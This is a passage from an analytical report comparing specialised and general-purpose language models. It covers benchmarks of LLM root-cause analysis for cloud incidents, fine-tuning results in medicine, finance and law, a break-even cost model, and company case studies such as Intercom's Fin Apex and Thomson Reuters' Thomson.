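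*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), a University of Waterloo study, examines the reasoning itself. The researchers ran six open-weight models, from 3B to 104B, through 48,000 simulated diagnoses on two systems. The models got ready-made alerts and a map of how the services connect, so weak data handling couldn't explain their mistakes. GPT-5 then labelled the errors in 3,073 of the records, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 30 and largely agreed with it. The researchers sorted the errors into 16 types in three groups. The table applies six of these types to the top-up outage.

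| Group | Error | How it would look in the top-up outage |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | Fabricated evidence | Citing a memory alert that no tool returned |
| General reasoning | Anchoring | Settling on billing at the first time-out and checking nothing else |
| Diagnostic knowledge | Confused source | Blaming billing because the time-outs are in its log |
| Diagnostic knowledge | Unjustified precision | Blaming one copy of customer-records without comparing the other two |
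| Procedure | Failure to update | Still calling billing overloaded after its processor use came back normal |
| Procedure | Repetition | Fetching the same log again and again |

The University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* reports that fabricated and insufficient evidence were the most common errors, while anchoring, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update were the most strongly associated with wrong answers. Even with three guesses, the best model named the right component and fault type in only 36% of cases on the easier system and 9% on the harder one.

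Qwen3 4B did almost as well as Qwen3 32B when the models got all the alerts at once, but when they had to write a plan and carry it out step by step, 87% of the 4B model's runs ended in an execution error. Small models had similar trouble in *Cloud-OpsBench*, where 45% of Qwen3 8B's tool calls on the smaller system repeated an earlier call.

The Waterloo team chose models that a company could run on its own machines, so it tested no frontier model. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study of five models on OpenRCA in which the main kinds of failure appeared in both weaker and stronger models. But stronger models seem to fail less often. Bi and colleagues ran the same cases three times. Agents using GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, solved about a third of the cases on some tries but not others, compared with 7–8% for agents using GPT-6.1 Sol.

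### A small model trained on one firm's incidents

Fine-tuning might give small models the investigative skill they lack. Edge Delta, which sells monitoring and AI agents for operations teams, fine-tuned a 32B model on 256 transcripts of investigations by its own agents. The model learned from the tool calls and final answers. Edge Delta's *Can a model you host yourself diagnose incidents like a frontier one?* describes a July 2026 test in which this model and the models it competed against each had seven read-only tools and up to 20 steps.

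The specialised model scored 0.95 on 30 of the firm's own incidents and 0.71 on 20 generic incidents, while GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 on both sets. An agent that missed the cause still got 0.29 for avoiding forbidden actions, so the number of incidents each model solved is a clearer measure.

| Model | Edge Delta's own incidents (of 30) | Generic incidents (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, fine-tuned | 28 | 12 |
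| 32B, before fine-tuning | 16 | 9 |
| 235B, general-purpose | 26 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | 20 |

Before fine-tuning, the model trailed GPT-5.5 by 14 incidents on Edge Delta's own systems and by 11 on other systems. Fine-tuning closed the first gap by 12 incidents and the second by only 3. The skill carried over a little, although a gain of three incidents out of 20 could be luck. Edge Delta kept the test transcripts out of training, but many of the 30 incidents from its own systems are variants of the same few crashes, and the training set probably contains related ones. This matters less if the model will only work on Edge Delta's systems, since real faults recur too. In both of the incidents that the fine-tuned model missed on those systems, it found the failing program but blamed the application instead of the Kubernetes event that caused the failure.

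A newer general-purpose model may do as much without task-specific training. On Edge Delta's separate RCA Bench, Qwen3 32B scores 0.356 and the newer Qwen3.8 27B scores 0.944, slightly above GPT-5.5.

### Is the limit the model or the evidence?

Sivko (2026), in *The hard part of AI root cause analysis*, argues that frontier models already reason well enough and fail mainly because they lack the right data. He gave eleven models the same summary, about 9,800 tokens long, of an incident in which someone had deliberately slowed the network between a service and its database. The database appeared to be the cause because its query times include the wait for the network. Five models, including all three closed frontier ones, found the cause and a complete fix. Four more found the cause but left the fix incomplete or ignored formatting instructions. Two failed, one of them by naming the database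 as the cause. Gemma 4 31B found the cause for about a tenth of a cent. The experiment covers a single incident, and Sivko's company, Coroot, sells the software that prepared the summary.

Huang and colleagues also think reasoning is no longer the main problem, but they point to missing knowledge of the particular system. In one of their cases, an agent blamed a network-error counter because it had jumped the most. An engineer who knew the system would have ignored that counter, which is always noisy under load, and noticed that processor use, normally near zero, had also risen, though by less. When the team added a store of such lessons, which grew with each diagnosis, average accuracy rose from 36.1% to 59.0%.

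Real incidents at Microsoft Azure support this view. *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which GPT-4o attributed a network error to faulty hardware, although Azure's engineers knew that the device was an ordinary Ethernet card that the user had included in the settings by mistake. Systems that went straight from the description of an incident to a cause were right in only 48% and 62% of cases. The TSGuard system consults notes built from past incidents and runs tests to check each guess, and it improved on the weaker of those systems by about a fifth. Neither team trained a model's weights, so a company can supply much of this knowledge without a specialised model. Supplying knowledge from past incidents doesn't always help, however. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, showing three models earlier successful investigations raised their average accuracy from 70% to 79% on the small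 system but lowered it from 58% to 56% on the large one.

*ORCA-Bench* is the main evidence that giving models access to the data is not enough. Its agents could reach the logs, measurements, traces and source code, but the best still failed three times in four at medium difficulty. Without the source code, the agents' scores fell by a further 9 to 16 points. They often settled on the most visible symptom, and so missed or misunderstood evidence that was available to them.

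Bi and colleagues come closest to separating the two limits, because they changed the model and the way it got its evidence independently.

| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with evidence that fixed rules selected | 60.4% | 74.4% |
| Codex, where the model searches for itself | 68.9% | 87.0% |

The stronger model added 14 to 18 points and the freer search 9 to 13, so both the model and the search method had been limiting results. Letting the same model think for longer added only two to four points. These results are awkward for designs such as *EviRCA* (2026), which extracts the evidence with fixed rules and uses the model only for the final step because it considers free exploration costly and unstable. Fixed rules can miss the decisive clue. In one RCAtlas case, a shopping-cart service couldn't reach the inventory service, which raised no errors because it had stopped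 receiving calls. An agent with a fixed procedure never read the logs and blamed the cart. Specialised products of this kind, with published designs built for fault-finding, scored 16–53% on three mid-priced models, against 65–77% for simple general harnesses.

### Small readers and a frontier planner

If small models can interpret evidence but can't run an investigation, a company could split the work. A frontier model would plan, and small models, perhaps specialised in the company's own log formats, would read the raw data and report back. Suppose an investigation involves 2 million tokens of logs. At $5 per million, a frontier model would read them for $10. A small model at $0.20 per million would read them for $0.40, and the frontier model would read 20,000 tokens of its findings for another $0.10.

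Using a small model to read the logs saves money only if a frontier model would otherwise read them all. Good agents instead write a database query or a short program to search the logs, and read only the results. The most accurate run on RCAtlas cost about 26 cents per case, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 85.6% for about five cents. Costs can still be high with other models and harnesses. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5.38 per task on ITBench-AA. A small model would be most useful for text that a program can't easily filter, such as engineers' notes or unfamiliar error messages, and for companies that handle thousands of alarms a day.

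The handover between reader and planner is a weak point. RCA-agent has the same split, although one model usually fills both roles, and its controller receives only the executor's summaries. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash it scored 63.3% on RCAtlas, against 85.6% for the same model in Codex, where it could read the data directly. The two harnesses also differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't test a frontier planner with small readers. But it suggests what could go wrong in the top-up outage. If the planner told a reader to look for errors in customer-records, the reader would correctly report that there were none.

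## How long does a specialised model's advantage last, and does it repay the cost?

Most of a specialised model's abilities are fixed when its training ends, while the general-purpose models on sale keep improving. The company that trained it has to recover the cost before a general-purpose model catches up. Earlier specialised models and several tests from 2026 give some idea of how long catching up takes and what makes a lead last.

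### Early leads in finance and medicine

Bloomberg, which sells financial data, announced BloombergGPT in March 2023. About half of the model's training text came from finance, and it beat open models of similar size on most of the financial tests that Bloomberg tried. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, and within months researchers found that GPT-4 did better on several of the same tests without special training in finance. In November 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which tests models on the research tasks of a financial analyst, were all general-purpose, led by Claude Fable 5.2 with 69.5%.

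The same thing happened in medicine, a little more slowly. Google's Med-PaLM 2, fine-tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5% in May 2023 on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. By November, Microsoft researchers had reached 90.2% with GPT-4 by using careful instructions and worked examples, without changing its weights. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) lists both fine-tuning and better instructions among the methods that brought models level with human experts on such questions.

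Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, argues that such leads shrink because general-purpose models now train on so much text that it already includes a good deal about any field. BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, trained on about 3.3 billion tokens. Its successor ModernBERT trained on 2 trillion, some 600 times as many.

To see what field-specific pre-training still adds, Meher fine-tuned ModernBERT to classify terrorist attacks and compared it with ConfliBERT, which other researchers had pre-trained on 33 million tokens about armed conflict. Both models are specialised, but ConfliBERT took far more work. It classified 79.3% of attacks correctly, against 75.5% for ModernBERT. The two performed almost identically on bombings and kidnappings, and Meher attributes nearly all of the gap to three rare types of attack. These make up 1.7% of cases, too few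 to explain a gap of almost four points, so ModernBERT presumably also mislabelled some common attacks. It may have labelled them as rare types, because the training gave those up to 136 times the weight of common ones.

For a telephone company, cheap fine-tuning probably provides most of the available benefit on common faults. Deeper training may help with rare faults, but the company has the fewest past cases of those.

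### When tuning helped in 2026, and when it didn't

Fine-tuning may not improve a model even in its own field. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the ordinary 8B Llama 3.1 model with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. In one task, the models had to choose the right definition, out of five, for a medical term in a line from a patient's record. UltraMedical was right in 74.1% of cases and the ordinary model in 76.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

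The other task was to decide whether a word was jargon in its context, since "tears" can mean crying or a muscle injury. The ordinary model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, barely better than chance. Of the 368 cases that UltraMedical got wrong and the ordinary model got right, 367 were ordinary words that it mistook for jargon. It also gave high probabilities to answers that were often wrong. This overconfidence is a serious fault in a hospital or a network control room, where people are most likely to act on confident answers. When Keng and Sun adjusted the influence of the few parts of the model responsible, UltraMedical caught up with the ordinary model. The tuning had probably biased its decisions without damaging its knowledge.

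When the purpose of tuning is to add knowledge, retrieval can often add the same knowledge more cheaply. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested this with the 27B Gemma model and its medical version, MedGemma. Each model wrote the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier studies. A panel of three other models graded each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one.

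| Material supplied | MedGemma | Gemma | MedGemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title only | 2.17 | 1.77 | 0.40 |
| Five retrieved summaries per query | 2.68 | 2.37 | 0.31 |
| Ten retrieved summaries per query | 2.46 | 2.31 | 0.15 |
| Summaries of exactly the right studies | 2.72 | 2.58 | 0.14 |

Ha and colleagues conclude that documents largely cancel out the benefit of tuning. That holds when the documents are exactly the right ones, because MedGemma's lead of 0.14 is then within the margin of error. But with five summaries per query, some of them irrelevant, MedGemma kept about three quarters of its original lead. Most companies have messy archives, so they might still gain something from tuning.

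Choosing a better model to begin with would help more. An untuned Qwen3 8B, less than a third of MedGemma's size, did at least as well as MedGemma both from the title alone (2.27) and with the right studies (2.72). The general-purpose Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 2.90 from the title alone, higher than MedGemma's score with the right studies. Tuning didn't protect against bad documents either. When the researchers reversed the findings in the summaries, every model's score fell to about 1.

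*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap in favour of general-purpose models. It tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about what a set of laboratory results does and doesn't support, with the spectra, gel images or microscope pictures attached. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3% and the four specialised science models 25.0%. The best specialised model, which has 397 billion weights, reached 29.0%, against 54.9% for Gemini 4 Argon.

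This is weaker evidence against specialisation than it looks. All four specialised models belong to the Intern family, and Han and colleagues did not compare them with their base models, so the science training may have improved a weak base. The team also works at Alibaba, whose general-purpose Qwen models were among those tested. Still, a laboratory choosing among these models would have had no reason to pick a specialised one.

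Doll and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research organisation in Germany have the best result for the other side. They filtered 5.1 billion words of German medical text out of a huge web collection and continued pre-training a 7B Qwen2.5 model on it. They then blended the new weights with the old ones to restore the model's ability to follow instructions. A judge model compared the small model's answers to medical questions with those of an untuned 24B Mistral model. The small model won 9% of these comparisons before the training and 31% after it. Its average on German medical exam questions rose from 59.1% to 65.3%, which closed about half the gap to the larger model's 71.9%.

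The tuned 7B model still lost most comparisons with a 24B model, which is itself far less capable than frontier models. The same method helped the 24B model much less. Its exam average rose by three points, but the judge preferred the untuned version's answers. Tuning seems to help most when the starting model is weak, and the 7B model was weak because it was small and had presumably seen little German medical text.

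Hospitals may still want the 7B model, because German data-protection rules favour models that run on a hospital's own machines. The specialised model then only has to beat other models small enough to run there. A telephone company that is not allowed to send its network data outside is in much the same position, and the comparison with frontier models hardly matters to it.

The other good reason to tune a model is to capture knowledge that nobody has written down. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to filter financial documents the way experts at the investment firm Bridgewater would. They report that it beat frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Investors find this kind of judgement hard to explain, so a company can't simply write it down for retrieval, but it can collect thousands of examples. The paper comes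 from Bridgewater and Thinking Machines, which sells the tuning service they used. Even so, their finding is consistent with the telecom results, where the tuned models' advantage came partly from cut-offs that the test question didn't state.

English medical vocabulary is the opposite case. It is all over the public internet, and a general-purpose model has already learned most of it.

### How fast the competition moves

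The most widely used measure of how fast general-purpose models improve comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers record how long skilled people need for a large set of mostly software tasks, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that rate of doubling, it would grow almost sevenfold in ten months.

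Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for models than tasks that take people 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold on METR's scale.

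It is also unclear how far the trend extends beyond tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so developers can train models heavily on these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added work that calls for judgement by asking models to design new evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

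*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths that analysts extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticises the extrapolations more than METR's measurements, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution in applying them to an office or a repair desk.

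Troubleshooting can be only partly checked, because an engineer can see whether the errors stopped after a repair but often can't be sure that the diagnosis on an old ticket was right. General-purpose models will therefore probably improve quickly at investigating faults, which resembles the software work they train on, and slowly at learning one company's unwritten habits. The telecom tests so far fit this prediction. On TeleLogs, the lead of specialised models fell from 62 points in the first comparison in 2025 to 17 in September 2026, although the specialised models had also improved. On Edge Delta's test, where models run the investigation themselves, the untuned Qwen3.8 27B scored 0.944 and the older Qwen3 32B scored 0.356. In that case, a company could have got most of the gain by waiting for the next free model.

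Some published leads are over models that newer ones have long since overtaken. Bacudo (2026), in *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment*, reports that a 12B banking model from Backbase, a banking software company, had a resolution rate 7.1 points higher than GPT-4.1's on customer queries at a large American financial institution, in a sample of 3,297 interactions. Live evidence like this is rare, and the lead is substantial. But the trial ran for seven months, or about two of METR's doublings, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. When the study came out in July 2026, GPT-5.5 was already available to OpenAI's customers. The study shows that the model was a good replacement for GPT-4.1, but not how it would have done against the models a bank could buy that summer.

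On this evidence, a company would be rash to count on a lead based on general skill lasting more than about a year. A lead based on private data could last much longer, but hardly anyone has tracked one long enough to know.

### The break-even rule

Training a model pays if

L × (S − U) > F

L is the number of months the specialised model remains the better choice. S is its monthly benefit, which is the saving on running costs plus the value of any extra cases it solves. U is the monthly upkeep, such as the salaries of the people who monitor and correct it. F is the up-front cost of data, tests and training, including failed attempts.

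Suppose a customer-service company handles 2 million requests a month. A frontier model costs it $0.05 per request and a specialised model would cost $0.01. The specialised model would also solve 2 points more of the cases, and each extra solved case is worth $0.99. The monthly benefit is then

2,000,000 × ($0.05 − $0.01) = $80,000 in running costs

2,000,000 × 0.02 × $0.99 = $39,600 in extra solved cases

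or $119,600 in all. If upkeep is $60,000 a month, $59,600 remains, and an up-front cost of $600,000 takes about ten months to recover. Med-PaLM 2's lead on exam questions didn't last that long.

The next table shows what happens when one or more of the assumptions change.

| Situation | Monthly benefit (S) | After upkeep (S − U) | Months to recover $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $119,600 | $59,600 | 10 |
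| No extra cases solved | $80,000 | $20,000 | 30 |
| Frontier price halves | $69,600 | $9,600 | 63 |
| Frontier price halves and no extra cases solved | $30,000 | −$30,000 | Never |
| Ten times the volume | $1,196,000 | $1,136,000 | 0.5 |
| Ten times the volume, price halves, no extra cases solved | $300,000 | $240,000 | 2.5 |

Whether a specialised model repays its cost depends mostly on how many requests it handles. At 2 million requests a month it may not, depending on how long its lead lasts and what OpenAI or Google charges next year. At 20 million it pays for itself in about two weeks, or within a quarter if its lead in quality disappears and the frontier price halves. At the original prices, it needs about a million requests a month just to cover its upkeep.

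The simple rule also slightly understates how long the lead must last, because it treats the lead as constant until it ends, when in practice it usually shrinks. If the 2 extra points fade steadily to nothing, the company needs about 15 months instead of 10. Some projects also fail outright, as UltraMedical did on jargon. If only three in five succeed, then even without fading, the average project needs a lead of about 17 months to break even.

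When a better open-weight model comes out, however, a company can fine-tune it on the same examples and check it with the same tests. If data and tests account for $450,000 of the original $600,000, a second round costs $150,000 and pays back in two and a half months. The examples and tests are therefore a lasting investment, even though the trained weights need regular replacement. A smaller project, such as a LoRA add-on that sorts fault tickets and is trained on a few hundred examples, should cost a small fraction of $600,000.

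### Intercom's summaries

Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, has published one of the few detailed accounts of such a switch. Before Fin looks up an answer, a model reads the conversation and condenses the customer's problem into one search query. GPT-4.1 used to do this. According to Intercom's *David vs Goliath* (2025), its instructions had grown to more than 5,000 tokens with over 80 examples, largely to explain which messages contain no problem, such as greetings, thanks and gibberish.

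Intercom split the job between two models. A small classifier, built on ModernBERT and trained on a million examples, now detects whether a conversation contains a problem. If it does, a 14B Qwen3 model, fine-tuned with LoRA on 60,000 recent conversations, writes the summary. The company first replayed old conversations to measure how often Fin could answer with each model in place.

| Model writing the summary | Share of queries Fin could answer |
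|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 55.0% |
| Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned only on conversations where the customer confirmed the answer | 36.4% |
| Qwen3 14B, untuned | 18.0% |

The 36.4% figure reflects a mistake that is easy to make in training. Conversations with a confirmed answer tend to be the clear ones, even though they look like the best possible training data. The model trained on them learned to write a summary only when the problem was obvious, and otherwise wrote nothing.

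Live tests with customers then compared the new models with the old setup. With the classifier, the cost per transaction fell by 5% and the share of queries answered fell by half a percentage point. The summariser cut the cost by a further 12.5% and lowered that share by a tenth of a point, with no change in customer satisfaction. The specialised model was therefore about as good as GPT-4.1 at the task and much cheaper.

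In *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026), Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, said the task might have cost "like a quarter million dollars a month", though he did not remember exactly, and that Intercom saved almost all of it. If so, and if the project cost as much as the one in the worked example, it would have paid for itself in a little over three months. If the $250,000 and the 12.5% describe the same saving, Fin cost about $2 million a month to run, and few companies' AI products cost that much.

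Intercom's saving could last longer than a lead in quality would. In *The Customer Service Revolution*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Reid said that GPT-4 was already intelligent enough for the vast majority of customer service, and that better models had added only a few points to Fin's results. If so, stronger general-purpose models have little left to improve, and the threat to Intercom's saving is a cheaper model. Intercom has since gone further with its own model, Fin Apex.

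### Cheaper ways to the same saving

The company should compare the specialised model with the cheapest arrangement that does the job without any training, which can be very cheap. The worked example compared it only with a frontier model.

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes an experiment on a banking benchmark. Models fail in different ways on the same instructions, so Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model. One version of the system also sent difficult situations to a larger model. The 7% covers only the cost of running the models, not developers' time. The method also needs a way to tell a successful run from a failed one, which is harder in troubleshooting than in a benchmark.

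Two other results support this. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that small models can match frontier models on many routine business tasks at 90% lower cost. An agent automatically rewrites the small model's instructions and tools. This works because the cases of a routine task are mostly difficult in the same ways, so instructions written once can help with all of them. In Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark*, a frontier model rewrote a benchmark's long policy documents as short steps and yes-or-no decisions. That alone raised GPT-5-mini's score by 22% and cut the number of tasks it never solved from six to three. Both claims are about particular benchmarks, and Quesma's comes from a company blog.

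If results like these hold up in ordinary use, they undermine the worked example. Suppose adapted instructions let a small, untrained model match the frontier model for a tenth of the cost, or half a cent per request. The specialised model, at one cent per request, would then cost $10,000 a month more to run than the small model. It would gain $39,600 a month from extra solved cases, but the company would still be $30,400 a month short of covering upkeep, so the training would never pay for itself, however long the lead lasted. At ten times the volume, the project would still earn $236,000 a month after upkeep, but only while the specialised model kept solving more cases.

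Adapting instructions also takes work, and a company may have to redo it whenever it changes models. But most of the effort goes into collecting test cases and deciding what counts as success, which a training project requires anyway, so trying instructions first adds little work. The same is true of storing a frontier model's solved cases and showing a cheap model the most similar ones.

Training a specialised model still has an advantage when there are very many short, similar requests that need fast answers. Airbnb uses a model to screen what its users write for violations of its policy on prices and payments. The model answers thousands of calls a minute, each within 200 milliseconds. Gibson and Elmalaha report in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* that a fine-tuned 2B model matched frontier models on 10,000 test examples, took under 100 milliseconds and cost about 1% as much, though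 the company was testing its own tool. They also argue that better instructions can only help up to a point, because no instructions can anticipate every lapse of common sense. At even 1,000 calls a minute, or 43 million a month, saving a fifth of a cent per call would be worth about $86,000 a month.

Suppose a telephone company's fault desk handles 20,000 faults a month. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash investigated the cases in RCAtlas, a test built from public datasets, for about five cents each. At that price, a month's faults would cost $1,000 to investigate, so savings on running costs could not cover a specialised model's $60,000 upkeep. The model would have to repay that cost through better diagnoses.

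A lead of 2 points would mean 400 more solved faults a month. To cover the upkeep and recover $600,000 in ten months, the company needs a benefit of $120,000 a month, so each extra solved fault would have to be worth about $300. A technician's wasted visit might cost that much, and an hour's outage for a business customer could cost far more. With a lead of 10 points, $60 per fault would be enough. That lead is plausible for faults that only the company's old tickets explain, but much less plausible for faults described in an equipment maker's manual, which a general-purpose model can look up.

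## Where have specialised models replaced general-purpose ones in working products?

Only a handful of companies have described replacing a general-purpose model with one of their own in a paid product. Most did so for only part of the work, and most of the published figures come from the companies themselves. The closest to a full replacement was in customer service.

### Fin Apex

The small summariser that Intercom introduced in 2025 only did preparatory work for Fin, and a frontier model still wrote the answers customers read. That model was at first a version of GPT and later Claude Sonnet 4.0. In March 2026 Intercom gave the job to its own model, Fin Apex 1.0. Within days, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, Apex was answering about 100% of English conversations by chat and email.

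Apex is a large model. Intercom told VentureBeat that it had started from an open-weight model with hundreds of billions of weights, but refused to name that model. It then trained the model further on years of its own customer-service data, including through reinforcement learning with rewards based on whether real customers' problems had been resolved. Intercom gave VentureBeat the resolution rates below, the share of customer issues that each model closed without a human stepping in.

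| Model | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| Fin Apex 1.0 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.6% |

Intercom also reported that Apex answered in 3.7 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest model, and cost about a fifth as much to run as a frontier model. The comparison must have used an unusual mix of cases or customers, because Fin averaged only 67% across all customers at the time. One large gaming company's rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%, but Apex replaced Sonnet 4.0 there, a model older than any in the table, so any newer model would have produced part of that gain.

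Intercom charges $0.99 for each case Fin resolves, and Fin resolves about 2 million a week. That comes to roughly $103 million a year, which fits the nearly $100 million in recurring revenue that Intercom reported. The two extra percentage points in resolution rate account for only about $2.8 million of that. Intercom's AI group had 60 people, who would cost $12 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each, although they work on more than Apex. Most of the return on Apex therefore probably comes from lower running costs.

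Intercom has since renamed itself Fin and released Apex 2.0, which combines a stronger base model with new training data. Fin reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than with Apex 1.0. If the 8.6% carries over to the resolution rate in the table, Apex 2.0 would reach about 79%, and a newer frontier model would have to beat GPT-5.4 by about eight points to match it. Fin hasn't published a comparison of Apex 2.0 with a newer frontier model. Its page for outside developers still compares Apex with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 and calls them the latest frontier models.

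The only newer frontier model in Fin's comparisons is Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026. Fin reported that Apex for Procedures, a separate model for cases that take several steps, achieved 15% more confirmed resolutions than Sonnet 5. It describes Sonnet 5 as the best frontier model it tested for this work but doesn't name the others. Fin has also moved phone support to a specialised model, releasing a phone agent in June that runs on the lighter Apex Flash (Roche, 2026, *Fin Launches Fin Voice 2 With 24.5% Higher Resolution Rates*).

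The product still uses general-purpose models. When Intercom launched Apex, it was a heavy customer of Anthropic, partly for other steps inside Fin. Fin still lists outside AI providers among the suppliers of its system. The number of Fin's tokens that go to these providers is unknown.

Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy the company for about $3.6 billion, and *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the purchase closed on September 10. Salesforce's announcement mentions Apex's lead over frontier models, but its linked evidence is the VentureBeat article, whose figures came from Intercom. The price is also weak evidence for the model, since Salesforce was buying a business with more than 30,000 corporate customers.

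### A legal model with a small share of the work

Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and tax information as well as news, sells lawyers an AI assistant called CoCounsel. In August 2026 it put its own model, Thomson, into one CoCounsel feature, Tabular Analysis. Thomson is the default, but SiliconANGLE reports that administrators can choose another model. Thomson Reuters says the feature can check up to 10,000 documents against up to 100 questions, or a million answers in one job. In a company takeover, the buyer's lawyers might use it to find every contract that the deal would cancel.

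*What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, according to Thomson Reuters's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, the company's Thomson model handles about 5 to 10% of inference (the computing work of running models) in CoCounsel. Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller ones handle the rest. The figure doesn't show how many requests Thomson handles.

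The company first tried simple LoRA fine-tuning, which improved the models at the target tasks but made them worse at others. For Thomson, it changed all the weights of the open-weight Qwen3.5 397B, starting with continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other text. Later stages included reinforcement learning on long research tasks, in which the model used the company's own search tools. *Thomson*, the company's technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues, compares the resulting model with its base and with other models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2 from June 2026.

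| Test | Thomson | Qwen3.5 397B (its base) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten legal tests | 78.4 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Processing legal documents | 79.7 | 74.1 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Coding | 39.9 | 43.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |

The training raised the legal average by five points. But GLM-5.2 did almost as well without legal training from Thomson Reuters, so here too, waiting for a newer free model would have given nearly the same average. Thomson's model has a larger lead on document processing, the task closest to its job in CoCounsel, but is still less than a point ahead of Opus 4.8. The training also lowered its coding score by four points, which hardly matters for contract review.

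Thomson did much better when experts compared answers side by side in tests run by Thomson Reuters. On legal questions, the experts preferred Thomson's answers 57% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 33% of the time, with the rest tied. On general questions, the split was 47% to 34%. Some of the preference may reflect style if the reviewers' tastes resembled those of the experts who supplied training data. Thomson Reuters has begun giving outside legal and AI academics access to the model, which should eventually provide a better check.

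The final training run took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in computing, about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole effort over two years, which included staff, experiments and payments to experts. A core team of about 30 scientists and engineers could draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and several trillion tokens of the company's own content. Chen and colleagues say most of the $40 million went on research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. Thomson Reuters (2026) has already changed the base model many times and expects to do so again.

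By the break-even rule, recovering $40 million over three years requires a benefit of $1.1 million a month after upkeep. If all of that came from lower running costs, and Thomson did a tenth of CoCounsel's work, running the whole product on frontier models would have to cost more than $11 million a month. That seems unlikely for a legal assistant, so the company must be counting on wider use, better products or independence from its suppliers. Thomson Reuters (2026) plans to put the model into more of its legal and tax products over the following year.

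### Coding, public and private

Cursor, a coding tool, had a different reason to train its own model. Two of its main suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, sell competing coding agents. Cursor launched its Composer 2 model on March 19, 2026, and within a day a developer found an identifier in its network traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open* quotes a Cursor executive saying that about a quarter of the training compute went into that base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Heavybit, a venture investor, argues that many AI products will follow this pattern.

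According to Lorica, Cursor chose Kimi after testing several open-weight models on coding knowledge and on its own code. It then trained the model in simulated workplaces, with tools like those in the product. Cursor offers Composer alongside other companies' models, so Composer replaces them only when programmers choose it. Coding is also among the fields where frontier models improve fastest, so a lead in quality is hard to keep. Cursor probably trained its own model more for price and independence from its competitors than for quality.

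Programmers at C3 AI, which sells software for building business AI applications, use a private framework called the Type System. Frontier models could not have learned it because it does not appear in public training data. Models that could look up C3's material through retrieval passed only 11% of the company's coding tests. With agents and tools, frontier models passed about 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes.

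C3 has therefore trained five generations of its own model, Narwhal, moving to stronger open-weight models as they appeared. Lorica reports that Narwhal handles C3-specific coding, documentation and customer support, while customers can use other models elsewhere on the platform. The test results explain why C3 wanted its own model, but they do not measure Narwhal. Most of the rise from 11% to 60% also came from better tools and needed no training. Still, C3's case is an exception to the idea that retrieval can supply any knowledge someone has written down, because a manual for an unfamiliar programming framework doesn't give a model practice in using it.

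Lorica also describes specialised models at Cisco and Reddit. Reddit's model took over moderation work that several models had shared, and reportedly missed fewer threats. The earlier models may well have been specialised too, in which case Reddit simplified its moderation but did not replace a general-purpose model.

### Network faults

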